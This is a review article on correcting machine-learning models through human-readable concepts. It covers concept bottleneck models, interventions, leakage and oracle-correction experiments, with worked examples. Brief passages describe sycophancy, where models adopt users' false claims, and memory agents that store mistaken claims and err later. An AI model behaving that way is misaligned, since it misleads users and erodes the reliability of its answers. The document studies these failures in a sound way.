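# When Domain Experts Correct AI Models Through Human Concepts: What the Evidence Shows

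## What it means to correct a model through concepts

Concept-level correction lets a person correct a machine-learning model in the vocabulary of the field the model works in. A concept is a feature that a person can name and judge, such as "irregular border" in a photograph of a mole or "bone spur" in a knee x-ray, and that serves as a step between the input and the answer. An expert who disagrees with the model changes the concept, or how the model uses it, instead of only replacing the answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, but people also correct language models in comparable ways, by rewriting a stored fact or pointing out a wrong step in an argument.

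Dermatologists describe a skin lesion using a shared vocabulary of shapes, surface changes and colours, then match the description to possible diseases. *DermKG* (2026) builds on this practice with a method that diagnoses from such descriptions alone. In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024), the system most often reported irregular borders, several colours and an atypical pigment network in melanomas, and even colour and well-defined borders in nevi, which are ordinary harmless moles. Suppose a model labels a mole's border as irregular and predicts melanoma, but a dermatologist sees a smooth edge in the same photograph. To correct the model, she changes "irregular border" from present to absent. The model recomputes its answer from the amended list of features, and the diagnosis becomes nevus.

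Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a tool of this kind to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged ten photographs, some of melanoma and some of seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The tool showed the model's diagnosis and its list of features beside each photograph. Each feature had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and moving a slider immediately updated the diagnosis. Seven participants moved at least one slider, making 93 changes in all, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Afterwards, the list of features was usually at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses were mostly no more accurate. The study is small, but it suggests that correcting a model's concepts does not necessarily improve its diagnoses.

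### The concept bottleneck model

The dermatologists were using a concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, which has two functions. The first, g, takes the input x (here, the pixels of a photograph) and returns a list of concept values, c = g(x), usually one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second, f, takes that list and returns the answer, y = f(c). The concepts are called a bottleneck because f never receives the photograph, only the concept values. Developers usually make g a large neural network and keep f simple, often a weighted sum, so that a person can see how much each concept contributes to the answer.

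To train such a model in its original form, developers need examples for which people have recorded both the concepts and the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the human concept labels from the image and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from those same human labels.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f from the values that g produces, mistakes included.
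- Joint training adjusts both functions together to reduce a single sum, (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts), where λ is a number the developer picks.

The choice of training method matters when someone later corrects the model. A correction gives f a true concept value, but f has learned from true values only under independent training. Joint training with a small λ puts little weight on concept accuracy, so the number labelled "irregular border" can shift towards whatever helps predict the answer.

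Human concept labels are expensive, and many newer models do without them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, describes two common substitutes. In one, a language model proposes the list of concepts and a second model, trained on captioned images, scores each picture against the list. In the other, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the data and a person or a language model names them afterwards. Both save labour, but they make it more likely that the model's concepts diverge from what an expert understands by the same words, a risk that Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*.

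The design also assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the answer. An incomplete concept set breaks this assumption. *DermKG* found concepts far more limiting for naming the exact disease than for naming its broad category. Leakage also breaks it, because the concept values then carry information about the answer that isn't part of what the concepts mean.

### Five acts that people call correction

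An **intervention** replaces a predicted concept value with a person's value, for one case, and recomputes the answer. In symbols, the expert changes the list of concept values from c to c′ and the model returns f(c′), while f and g stay the same. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who realises that a bone spur predicted by the model is an image artefact and changes that value. They stress that this changes a number in the model, not the knee itself. In their other example, swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a mistaken value for swelling can still improve the model's grade, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

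An intervention applies to only one case. If the model misreads the same kind of artefact tomorrow, the radiologist has to correct it again, and if she is wrong, the error affects one patient. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) built a system to reuse corrections. It stores each correction with a numerical encoding of the image, then applies the correction automatically to new images with similar enough encodings. A bad correction would therefore also be applied to every case that resembles the first. It is unclear how much damage this would do, because the simulated users in their experiments always supplied true values.

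**Removing a concept** takes it out of the model for all cases. Enouen and Galhotra describe a bird expert who inspects a classifier, finds that it relies on backgrounds such as "beach" or "grass", and removes those concepts. Single-case interventions would not repair this fault, because the model may identify the concepts in every photograph correctly and still follow a bad rule. Removal lasts until someone restores the concept or retrains the model. Retraining may be necessary anyway, because the remaining concepts can carry traces of the removed one, and a model that relied on it heavily may perform poorly without it. If the expert mistakenly removes an informative concept, predictions will be worse in every later case where it would have helped.

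**Model editing** changes a specific piece of what a trained model has stored, without full retraining. Most language models have no list of named concepts for an expert to adjust. Their factual knowledge is stored in the weights, the numbers set by training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the Space Needle, is located in, Seattle) and replace the object by making a calculated change to the weights of one layer. The change stays in that copy of the model, so a mistaken edit misinforms users who had no part in the decision and probably don't know that anyone made it.

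Correcting a language model in conversation changes the text from which it computes its next reply, not its weights, so the correction can have no effect once that text is gone. Users do not always realise this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents people referring to earlier conversations as though the model had access to them. Timing also matters within a conversation. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a small model's recovery rate fell over eight turns from 0.42 to 0.04 after a generic correction and from 0.79 to 0.50 after a more directed one. Between sessions, recovery held up only where the saved memory had kept the original source.

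It is harder to say how long a correction lasts when an assistant has a memory. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, sorts users' corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation, and those worth keeping long term. Such sorting seems to be needed. In a user study of *PAIR* (2026), a conversational companion, six participants described feedback that the system had taken in, while nine described corrections that did not persist or had given up correcting. Mistaken claims, however, can persist. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that accept a user's claim in one chat, save it in their notes, and make errors because of it in a later one. Two turns spent explicitly editing the notes lowered one agent's later failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9%, but about three quarters of the saved claims remained. A user's mistake in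 conversation therefore mainly harms that user, but the harm may last well beyond the conversation.

An **override** is a user's decision to reject the system's advice. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug despite an alert, or write "benign" where the model proposed "malignant". An override applies to one case and doesn't change the system. As with an intervention, the patient bears the consequences if the doctor is wrong. But an override provides less to learn from, because it shows that the expert disagreed with the answer without showing which feature they disagreed about.

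### Four questions to put to a study

Evaluating a correction involves checking whether the output changed as intended, whether accuracy rose, what else changed, and whether confidence stayed in line with accuracy. A good result on one of these checks does not imply a good result on any other.

Uptake is how often a correction changes the output in the intended direction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) studied uptake in language models and showed that they fail to incorporate external feedback fully, and that trying different sampling strategies brought only modest gains. Low uptake is harder to interpret in a CBM. In the dermatology study, 79 of the 93 slider changes left the diagnosis unchanged, but Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 as exploring the model or expressing uncertainty. Even a sincere correction may rightly leave the diagnosis unchanged if the other features outweigh it.

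High uptake doesn't mean the correction is true. Meng and colleagues, for example, edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, so an edited model that answers "Paris" has taken up the correction completely but is wrong. They used false statements on purpose because a model could not have learned them in its original training.

To find out whether accuracy rose, a researcher needs an independent record of the right answers and needs to know what the model, or the person, would have answered without the correction. A net gain can hide harmful corrections, after which a previously right answer becomes wrong. If a model goes from 70 right answers in 100 to 75, the corrections may have fixed five answers and spoiled none, or fixed fifteen and spoiled ten. Only a count of individual cases can distinguish the two.

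Side effects are changes in a model's behaviour on cases or facts that the correction was not about. Research on model editing has the most developed vocabulary for them. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) explains it with an edit to make a model name Claudia Sheinbaum as the president of Mexico. *Reliability* means that the model gives her name when asked the edited question, *generality* that it still does when the question is reworded as "Who currently leads Mexico?", and *locality* that its answers on unrelated matters stay the same. *SCAN* (2026) adds a check on general ability, since editing can also degrade a model's reasoning more broadly.

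The scores can differ widely. *KLOD* (2026) reports that after 3,000 successive edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, scored 99.70 out of 100 for reliability and 44.75 for locality, which was the best locality of any editing method in the comparison. Anyone who measured only uptake would have judged the edits nearly perfect. An intervention on a CBM cannot do this kind of damage because it leaves both functions unchanged, though it may well affect how much the person trusts the model on the next case.

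Calibration is the match between a person's or model's stated confidence and the share of their answers that are right. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten, and if they are right less often, the person or model is overconfident. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured accuracy and confidence separately in 705 people. Help from a concept bottleneck model with adjustable concepts raised accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails from 76% to 83%, while confidence stayed about the same. The same kind of help raised accuracy at telling two species of sparrow apart from 73% to 83%, and confidence rose as well. So one cannot infer confidence from accuracy. These averages do not measure calibration either, because that requires comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence.

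A study's design largely determines which of the four questions it can answer. Patrício and colleagues simulated a clinician by replacing every predicted concept with the dataset's true label, which is called an oracle correction. This can show whether accuracy rises when the expert is always right, but it includes no fallible expert and no human confidence to measure. In an editing benchmark, the "right" answer is whatever the editor specified, so the reliability score would be the same whether that answer was true or false. A conversational test needs some false corrections to detect sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's claim even when it is false. If every correction is true, a model that weighs the evidence and a model that gives way to anybody will both do well.

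### Why overrides belong with corrections

Every correction begins with an expert who disagrees with a model, and no method of correction can do much good if the expert is usually wrong. Overrides show that disagreement separately from how the model would respond to it, but someone has to establish whether the expert or the model was right, as well as count the overrides.

The more accurate a model is, the better people must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for their disagreements to be worth acting on. In the sparrow task, Bogani and colleagues arranged for the model to be right on 80% of the pictures. Participants who could adjust the concepts answered correctly on 89% of the pictures the model had classified correctly and 60% of those it had got wrong. There were only two species to choose from, so participants who got a picture wrong when the model had it right, or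 right when the model had it wrong, must have rejected the model's first answer. Over 100 pictures, that makes roughly 9 mistaken disagreements and 12 justified ones, so people were right in a little under 60% of their disagreements with the model. If the model had been right on 95% of the pictures and people had behaved the same way, that share would have dropped to about 22%. The participants were members of the public, not ornithologists, and people might contradict a better model less often, but the same arithmetic applies to experts.

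## Why a correct correction can give a wrong answer

An expert can be right about a concept and still make the model's answer worse. This can happen even in an ordinary model with only two concepts and a simple rule.

### Errors that cancel out

Imagine a model that decides whether a mole needs a biopsy from two concepts, irregular border (c1) and several colours (c2), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes

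score = 2·c1 + 2·c2 − 1

and the answer is "yes" if the score is above zero, which happens whenever at least one of the features is present. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of "yes".

Suppose the mole has an irregular border and a single colour. The true values are (1, 0) and the right answer is "yes". The model gets both concepts wrong and predicts (0, 1), which gives the same score as the true values, so its answer is still right. A dermatologist then notices that the mole has only one colour and sets c2 to 0.

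| Concept values (c1, c2) | Score | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| Colours corrected (0, 0) | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| Border corrected (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| Both corrected (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | yes |

Her correction is accurate, but it makes the answer wrong. Correcting the border too makes the answer right again. If she had corrected only the border, the answer would have stayed right, but its probability would have been 0.95 instead of the 0.73 that the true features warrant.

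The same reasoning applies to any score that is a weighted sum of concepts. Each concept contributes an error e, equal to its weight times the difference between its predicted and true values, and these errors add up to a total error E. Correcting one concept leaves an error of E − e, which is smaller in size than E only if e has the same sign as E and less than twice E's magnitude. In the biopsy example the two errors are −2 and +2, so E is zero and correcting either concept alone makes the score wrong.

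Something like this may happen in trained models. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models sort pictures of robots into two types, using a rule the researchers had set. ECBM, a variant of the CBM, was right 87.3% of the time without corrections, 85.0% when given the true value of at most one concept per robot, and 91.0% when given the true values of all concepts. Cancelling errors could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that ECBM's uncorrected predictions also use its encoding of the image, and it may lose some of that information when someone corrects a concept.

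### The break-even point for a fallible expert

The dermatologist in the example was right about both concepts. Real experts will sometimes change a value that was already correct. Let q be the share of the model's concepts that are wrong, h the rate at which people change wrong concepts, and r the rate at which they change right ones. They then repair a share q·h of all concepts and spoil a share (1 − q)·r. Concept accuracy was 1 − q, and it becomes

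1 − q + q·h − (1 − q)·r,

so it rises only if q·h > (1 − q)·r.

This condition is hard to meet when the model is already accurate. If 10% of its concept values are wrong, people must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong value as a right one to raise concept accuracy. If 5% are wrong, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. At that error rate, even someone who corrects every error will lower concept accuracy if they also change more than about 5.3% of the right values.

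An expert who re-enters the whole list with accuracy a has h = a and r = 1 − a. The condition then reduces to a > 1 − q, so she has to be more accurate than the model. An expert who changes only the values she feels sure about can improve the list even if she is less accurate than the model overall, provided that her confidence is a good guide to when she is right.

The formula assumes that each concept is either present or absent and that every change is a lasting switch from one to the other. Someone who moves a slider to see what happens and then moves it back has neither fixed an error nor introduced one, so measured rates of human intervention fit the formula only if they exclude such changes.

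It also treats all concepts as equally important, which they rarely are. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. A standard CBM achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when it used the expert's corrections, but only 11% when it used the language model's. The language model's errors clustered on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone, the gains swapped too.

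### When the expert has to sound certain

A correction can also leave the answer right but make the model overconfident. For example, suppose a model uses one concept, c, and computes its score as 4·c − 2. An expert is 75% sure that the concept is present, but the interface accepts only 0 or 1. She enters 1, which makes the score 2 and the probability of "yes" 0.88.

In a quarter of such cases, though, the concept will be absent, and the probability should be 0.12. Averaging over her doubt gives

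0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69.

If the rule is sound and her 75% is well calibrated, the right answer will be "yes" in 69% of these cases, but the model's stated confidence is 88%. A study that counted only right answers would not detect this overconfidence, because the model answers "yes" at either confidence level. Letting her enter 0.75 would lower the model's confidence to 73%, which is still slightly too high because the logistic function is not linear.

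Koh and colleagues forced this sort of certainty in their bird classifier. They marked a concept as present by setting it to the 95th percentile of the raw values the model had produced for it in training, and as absent by setting it to the 5th. This certainty did not harm calibration in their experiment, because their simulated expert was never unsure. They call their results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes in identifying concepts.

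Some models already average their answers over uncertain concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a "hard" CBM, whose answer function accepts only 0s and 1s. The program draws many complete lists of concept values according to their predicted probabilities, computes an answer for each list, and averages the answers. If an expert is 75% sure that a concept is present, the program could mark it present in 75% of the lists.

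### How concept values come to hold hidden information

Many CBMs are "soft", meaning that the answer function receives the concept probabilities themselves. This usually improves accuracy, but it also makes leakage possible. Havasi and colleagues explain leakage with an animal classifier that has two concepts, fur and tail. Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts alone can't distinguish them. But the concept function works from the whole picture, so it can output a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail whenever the animal is a cat, and the reverse whenever it is a dog. The answer function can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two numbers.

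Joint training rewards this because, as the previous section described, it minimises (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). Suppose that for a picture of a cat the concept function outputs 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, when it could have output 0.99 for both. On the logarithmic scale that classifiers commonly use for error, the lower value for tail adds about 0.02 to the concept error. Without the gap, the model could only guess between cat and dog, giving an answer error of 0.69. With the gap, the answer error can fall almost to zero. The gap can therefore lower the total for any λ below about 34, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their bird classifier.

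Now suppose the answer function computes a score of 500 × (fur − tail), and the model answers "cat" when the score is above zero. For the cat, the score is 10 and the model is almost certain of the right answer. An expert sees a tail in the picture and sets that concept to 1. She has only confirmed what the model had already predicted, but the score is now 500 × (0.99 − 1) = −5, and the model gives "dog" a probability of more than 99%. If she confirms the fur too, the score is zero and the model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each.

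The numbers here are invented, but leakage on a similar scale occurs in practice. Havasi and colleagues jointly trained a bird classifier with λ at 0.01. It named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs, but got all 112 concepts right in 0.1% of them. When they supplied true concept values, their jointly trained models quickly became less accurate. The concept lists in these experiments were complete, so missing concepts can't have been the cause.

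Leakage can occur even when the concept function is trained first, before it has any contact with the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits to output the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, though none of the images showed a 4 or a 5. A second network then predicted from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Since the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, the second network should have done no better than 50%, but it reached 69%. The probability of a 4 depends on how far an image lies from the first network's boundary for 4s, and that distance carries some information about which other digit it is.

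Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 removes much of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. A soft model still reached high accuracy, while rounding lowered it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Averaging many rounded predictions kept this benefit and still accounted for uncertainty about the concepts, whereas averaging unrounded ones brought back some leakage. Rounding doesn't stop all leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect.

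Leakage is also easy to overlook because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it doesn't directly lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues tested for it in a CBM whose concept labels came from an automatic image-labelling model. Correcting all the CBM's concepts to match those labels lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They then replaced its concept values with its own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though rounding didn't contradict any of the predictions, so the drop didn't depend on any concept having been wrong. They conclude that the model had been relying on information in the unrounded values. Part of the drop might have another cause, since an answer function that has learned from intermediate values may handle exact 0s and 1s badly.

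### When the list of concepts is too short

A concept set is incomplete when the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack. In symbols, I(y; x | c) > 0. Here I stands for mutual information, and the expression measures how much the input x would reduce uncertainty about the answer y for someone who already knew the concepts c. Havasi and colleagues turn this into a completeness score,

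I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is 1 if the concepts hold all the relevant information and 0 if they hold none of it.

Missing concepts can also cause a model to leak. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task from three independent numbers, in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. When the first two signs agree, they determine the answer. When they differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third number, so predictions based only on the two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time.

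The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. A network that received the two true concepts reached 0.875, but a jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because its values for them also contained information about the third number. The researchers also gave the model a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not consistently capture it and sometimes held information about the other two concepts instead.

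Mahinpei and colleagues didn't test corrections on this model, but the effect of correcting it follows from its design. If an expert enters the true values of both concepts as exact 0s and 1s, the answer function gets no information about the third number, so accuracy can't exceed 75%, however high it was before. The expert's corrections are right, but they remove information that she can't restore because the model has no concept for it.

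In a model without leakage, an incomplete set of concepts does less damage, but it still limits what corrections can achieve. In one version of the robot task, the concept list covered only the foot types that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the robots in the test had other types. With every listed concept corrected, the standard CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list contained the concepts that the rule used, the figures were 91% and 93%.

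Experts can sometimes supply information that the input lacks. Havasi and colleagues mention the colour of a bird's belly, which may decide the species but be hidden in the photograph. Someone who saw the bird could enter that concept and do better than any model working from the picture alone. This adds evidence rather than correcting a misreading, but the two look the same in a chart of accuracy after intervention.

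### A formal measure of whether corrections help

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define "intervenability" as the average amount by which corrections reduce a model's error. In the notation used here, with L as the error of an answer and c′ as the concept values after the intervention, it is

the average of L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y)

over all cases and over the corrections that people might make. A positive value means that corrections help on average, and a negative value means that they do harm. The corrections come from a strategy, written π, which specifies which concepts change and to what values. It can describe a perfect expert or a fallible one, and the corrections of real people can take its place.

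A figure for intervenability means little without the strategy used, because the strategy can decide the result. In the biopsy example, correcting the colours alone raises the logarithmic error by 1.00, correcting the border alone lowers it by 0.26, and correcting both leaves it unchanged. For this one mole, intervenability is therefore zero if the expert corrects everything and about −0.37 if she corrects one of the two at random.

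A low value doesn't always mean the model is at fault. Laguna and colleagues point out that corrections should make little difference if the concepts are irrelevant to the answer, or if the model already captures them almost perfectly.

Their experiments support the concern about incomplete concept sets. They generated data in which 120 concepts determined the answer and gave the models only 30 of them. True corrections lowered the performance of a CBM built on top of an already trained network. They suggest this may be due to leakage. On chest x-rays, corrections to the same type of model helped slightly, had no effect or did harm. They had more success with ordinary neural networks that they trained further to increase intervenability directly. On artificial data with a complete concept set, this training also made the network's predicted probabilities more accurate without any corrections.

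### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against treating leakage as a fault to remove, as most researchers do. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Developers who want accuracy therefore have to let other information through, and the problem is how to do so without spoiling corrections.

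The paper's solution is "benign leakage", in which each concept's representation should divide into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder that it leaves alone. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders to hold the information about the answer that the concepts lack, so that I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), where R is all the remainders together. *Localisation* requires each concept's own information to be in the part that changes. The fur and tail example does not meet these requirements, because the clue to the species is in the numbers that the expert overwrites.

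Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a training penalty for wrong answers when every concept has its true value. The main demonstration uses bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the concepts reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The first model predicted the concepts about as well as the second and responded better to true corrections. On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in the two models' answer functions.

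This evidence refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it gives weaker support to the stronger claim that a leaky model reasons much as a non-leaky one does. The two models may share five large weights while 500 smaller ones together have more influence on the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing, and offers only a hypothesis for why the extra training term should produce localisation. The paper acknowledges that leaked information may consist of accidental patterns in the training data, but sets this concern aside. It also mentions a separate danger, leakage poisoning, where leakage makes corrections much less effective on inputs unlike the training data.

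Removing information can also help. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise concept values for carrying more information about the input than they need. On bird photographs, this raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to 72.7%, and they report that corrections became more effective. So at least some of the leaked information is of no use to the model. But a network without concepts reached 91.9% on the same task, so the penalty closed only a small part of the gap.

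The robot experiments partly support both sides. One of the leaky designs, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single number. When the foot types were missing from the concepts, it was right 85.8% of the time before any correction, compared with 77.6% for the standard CBM. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy to only 87.6%, while the standard model's rose to 85.7%. Leakage had already made up for much of what the concept list lacked, so the expert had less to add. The model's internal numbers did contain the missing foot shape, but Skirzyński and colleagues found that it was in a form that a model trained on the familiar types could not decode.

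The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2026 paper suggests. Havasi and colleagues set out to eliminate leakage, but they also add unlabelled values to their model when concepts are missing, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage. Both approaches keep the extra information out of the numbers that an expert overwrites. The worked examples suggest that this separation matters more than whether the model has extra information.

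They still differ over what the expert can learn from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list, whether it leaks or not. That is true of the right answer, but a model that uses only its listed concepts can fully explain its own answer, even a wrong one. If an expert agrees with every concept in such a model but disagrees with the answer, she knows the fault is in the rule or the list. In the bird model with 500 extra values, the fault could also be in those values, which she can't inspect or correct.

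## Experiments in which the true labels stand in for the expert

Most of the evidence that concept corrections work comes from experiments without an expert. Researchers start with a dataset whose concepts people have already labelled, and a program copies those labels into the model as oracle corrections. The procedure has hardly changed since Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020. The program corrects one concept, or a group of related ones such as all the wing colours, in every test image and recomputes the model's answers. It then repeats this with two, three and more, producing a curve of accuracy against the number of concepts replaced. When the order of corrections is random, researchers average several runs (Galliamov and colleagues used five).

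### Knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues' medical test used knee x-rays from people who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and from these a severity grade between 0 and 3. The researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true labels, always in the same order, which they set by how much replacing each concept alone had helped on a separate set of x-rays. Replacing the first two cut the typical size of the model's errors (the root mean squared error) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

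The benefit depended on how the model was trained. Independent training, in which the answer function learns from true concept values, gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were replaced, but slightly higher error than the alternatives when none were. In a jointly trained model that put very little weight on concept accuracy (λ was 0.01 instead of 1), true concept values made the grades slightly worse. Galliamov and colleagues saw a related problem in soft, jointly trained models, whose accuracy dipped partway through the corrections.

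Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that computed the grade with a simple weighted sum, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before any corrections. This result has no good explanation, but it means a developer can't tell from a model's accuracy how much corrections will help.

### Why it can take a dozen corrections

The most common test bed is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually describe each bird by 112 yes-or-no attributes, sorted into 28 groups, and one correction fills in a whole group. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a baseline CBM needed an average of 13 corrections per image, nearly half the groups, to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%.

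Part of the reason is that most of the predictions being replaced were already correct. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3.4% of attributes wrong, or roughly four of the 112. Even if each error were in a different attribute group, only about one group in seven would contain one. Replacing a correct prediction can still help a little, for example by raising a probability from 0.8 to 1, but many species share any given wing colour, and a single feature seldom identifies the species.

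Singhi and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which is that the model treats every concept separately. If someone confirms that a bird has white wings, the prediction for "white belly" doesn't change, although the two often go together. Their remedy, concept realignment, adds a small neural network between the concept list and the answer function. After each correction, the network revises only the concepts that the user hasn't confirmed or corrected. They trained it by simulating sequences of corrections and penalising any difference between its revised list and the dataset's labels.

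On CUB, the baseline needed about 24 corrections to reach 93.9%, its accuracy with every concept replaced, while the model with realignment needed about 16. On a collection of animal pictures with 85 attributes, realignment reduced the corrections needed to reach 98% accuracy from 19 to 12. The gain was smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the model had only eight concepts and its accuracy stayed below 38% even when all of them were correct. Realignment makes better use of the available concepts but can't make up for missing ones.

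In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) also make one correction change several concepts, but they link concepts by category instead of by which ones tend to occur together. In an ordinary CBM, a user can switch off "animal" and leave "dog" on. Their model places concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to branching hierarchies, and gives each concept a cone that should contain its more specific descendants. Suppressing a concept also suppresses everything in its cone. In simulated corrections of wrong answers, this model switched to the right answer for 19% more images than a comparable model without the hierarchy.

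### Choosing which concept to ask about

If each correction takes an expert's time, the order of corrections matters. An intervention policy is a rule for choosing which concept to correct next. Singhi and colleagues credit Shin and colleagues (2023) with an extensive study of such policies that considered both accuracy and the time required. One widely used policy picks the concept with the least certain prediction, meaning the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Singhi and colleagues found it much better than random choice and used it for their main experiments. The 13 corrections per bird were therefore needed even with a fairly good policy.

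A model's uncertainty about a concept does not measure whether the concept matters to the answer. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to account for this by training a set of small decision trees to imitate the answer function. For each image, their program finds the combinations of up to three concepts that the trees used, and ranks first those whose contribution differs most between the possible answers. On bird images, correcting concepts in this order raised accuracy much faster than following a ranking based on the weights of the original linear answer function.

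They also tested the policies on news articles and restaurant reviews. One reviewer praised the food and service but wished the music had been quieter. The model predicted five stars instead of the reviewer's four because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. Only the tree-based policy led to a successful correction, and it needed just one step. Across the two text datasets, the ranking based on linear weights did worse than choosing concepts at random. A policy that works with one kind of model or data may therefore work poorly with another.

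Realignment has a similar limitation. Singhi and colleagues found that when corrections came in random order, a network trained with the uncertainty policy was less effective than one trained on random orders. A real expert would probably correct whatever she noticed first, and nobody knows that order in advance.

### Counting the answers that corrections spoil

An accuracy curve shows only the net effect of corrections. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, also counted how many wrong answers their corrections fixed and how many right answers they made wrong. Their model turns both the picture and the name of each possible class into lists of concept values, then chooses the class whose list best matches the picture's. In their main test, they added a fixed amount to the predicted value of every concept that the labels marked as present, instead of replacing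 the value, and left the other concepts unchanged. The table shows their results on CUB.

| Change to the picture's concept values | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
| Mild boost to labelled concepts | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Boost twice as large | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Boost four times as large | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
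| All values replaced with labels | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

The two right-hand columns are percentages of different totals, because the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones. The mild boost fixed wrong answers for about 827 photographs and spoiled right answers for about 439, roughly one harmful correction for every two useful ones. Larger boosts fixed hardly any more errors but spoiled many more right answers. The last row is closest to the standard protocol with every concept replaced, and it lowered the model's accuracy by almost 18 points. Shi and colleagues point out that full replacement discards the strength of each concept and treats anything missing from the labels as absent.

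To check whether the meaning of the labels mattered, they ran a permuted-label control. They shuffled the link between labels and concepts, so that a label for a red beak might boost the value for a long tail. Each picture still received the same number of boosts, and the pattern of common and rare labels stayed the same. With shuffled labels, the mild boost lowered accuracy on CUB to 53.54%, compared with 83.16% when labels and concepts matched. Boosting just any handful of concepts would therefore not have helped. Galliamov and colleagues got a comparable result by replacing some of the concepts with random ones. The average height of the accuracy curve for their standard model on CUB fell from 54.4 to 32.1 when 64 concepts were random.

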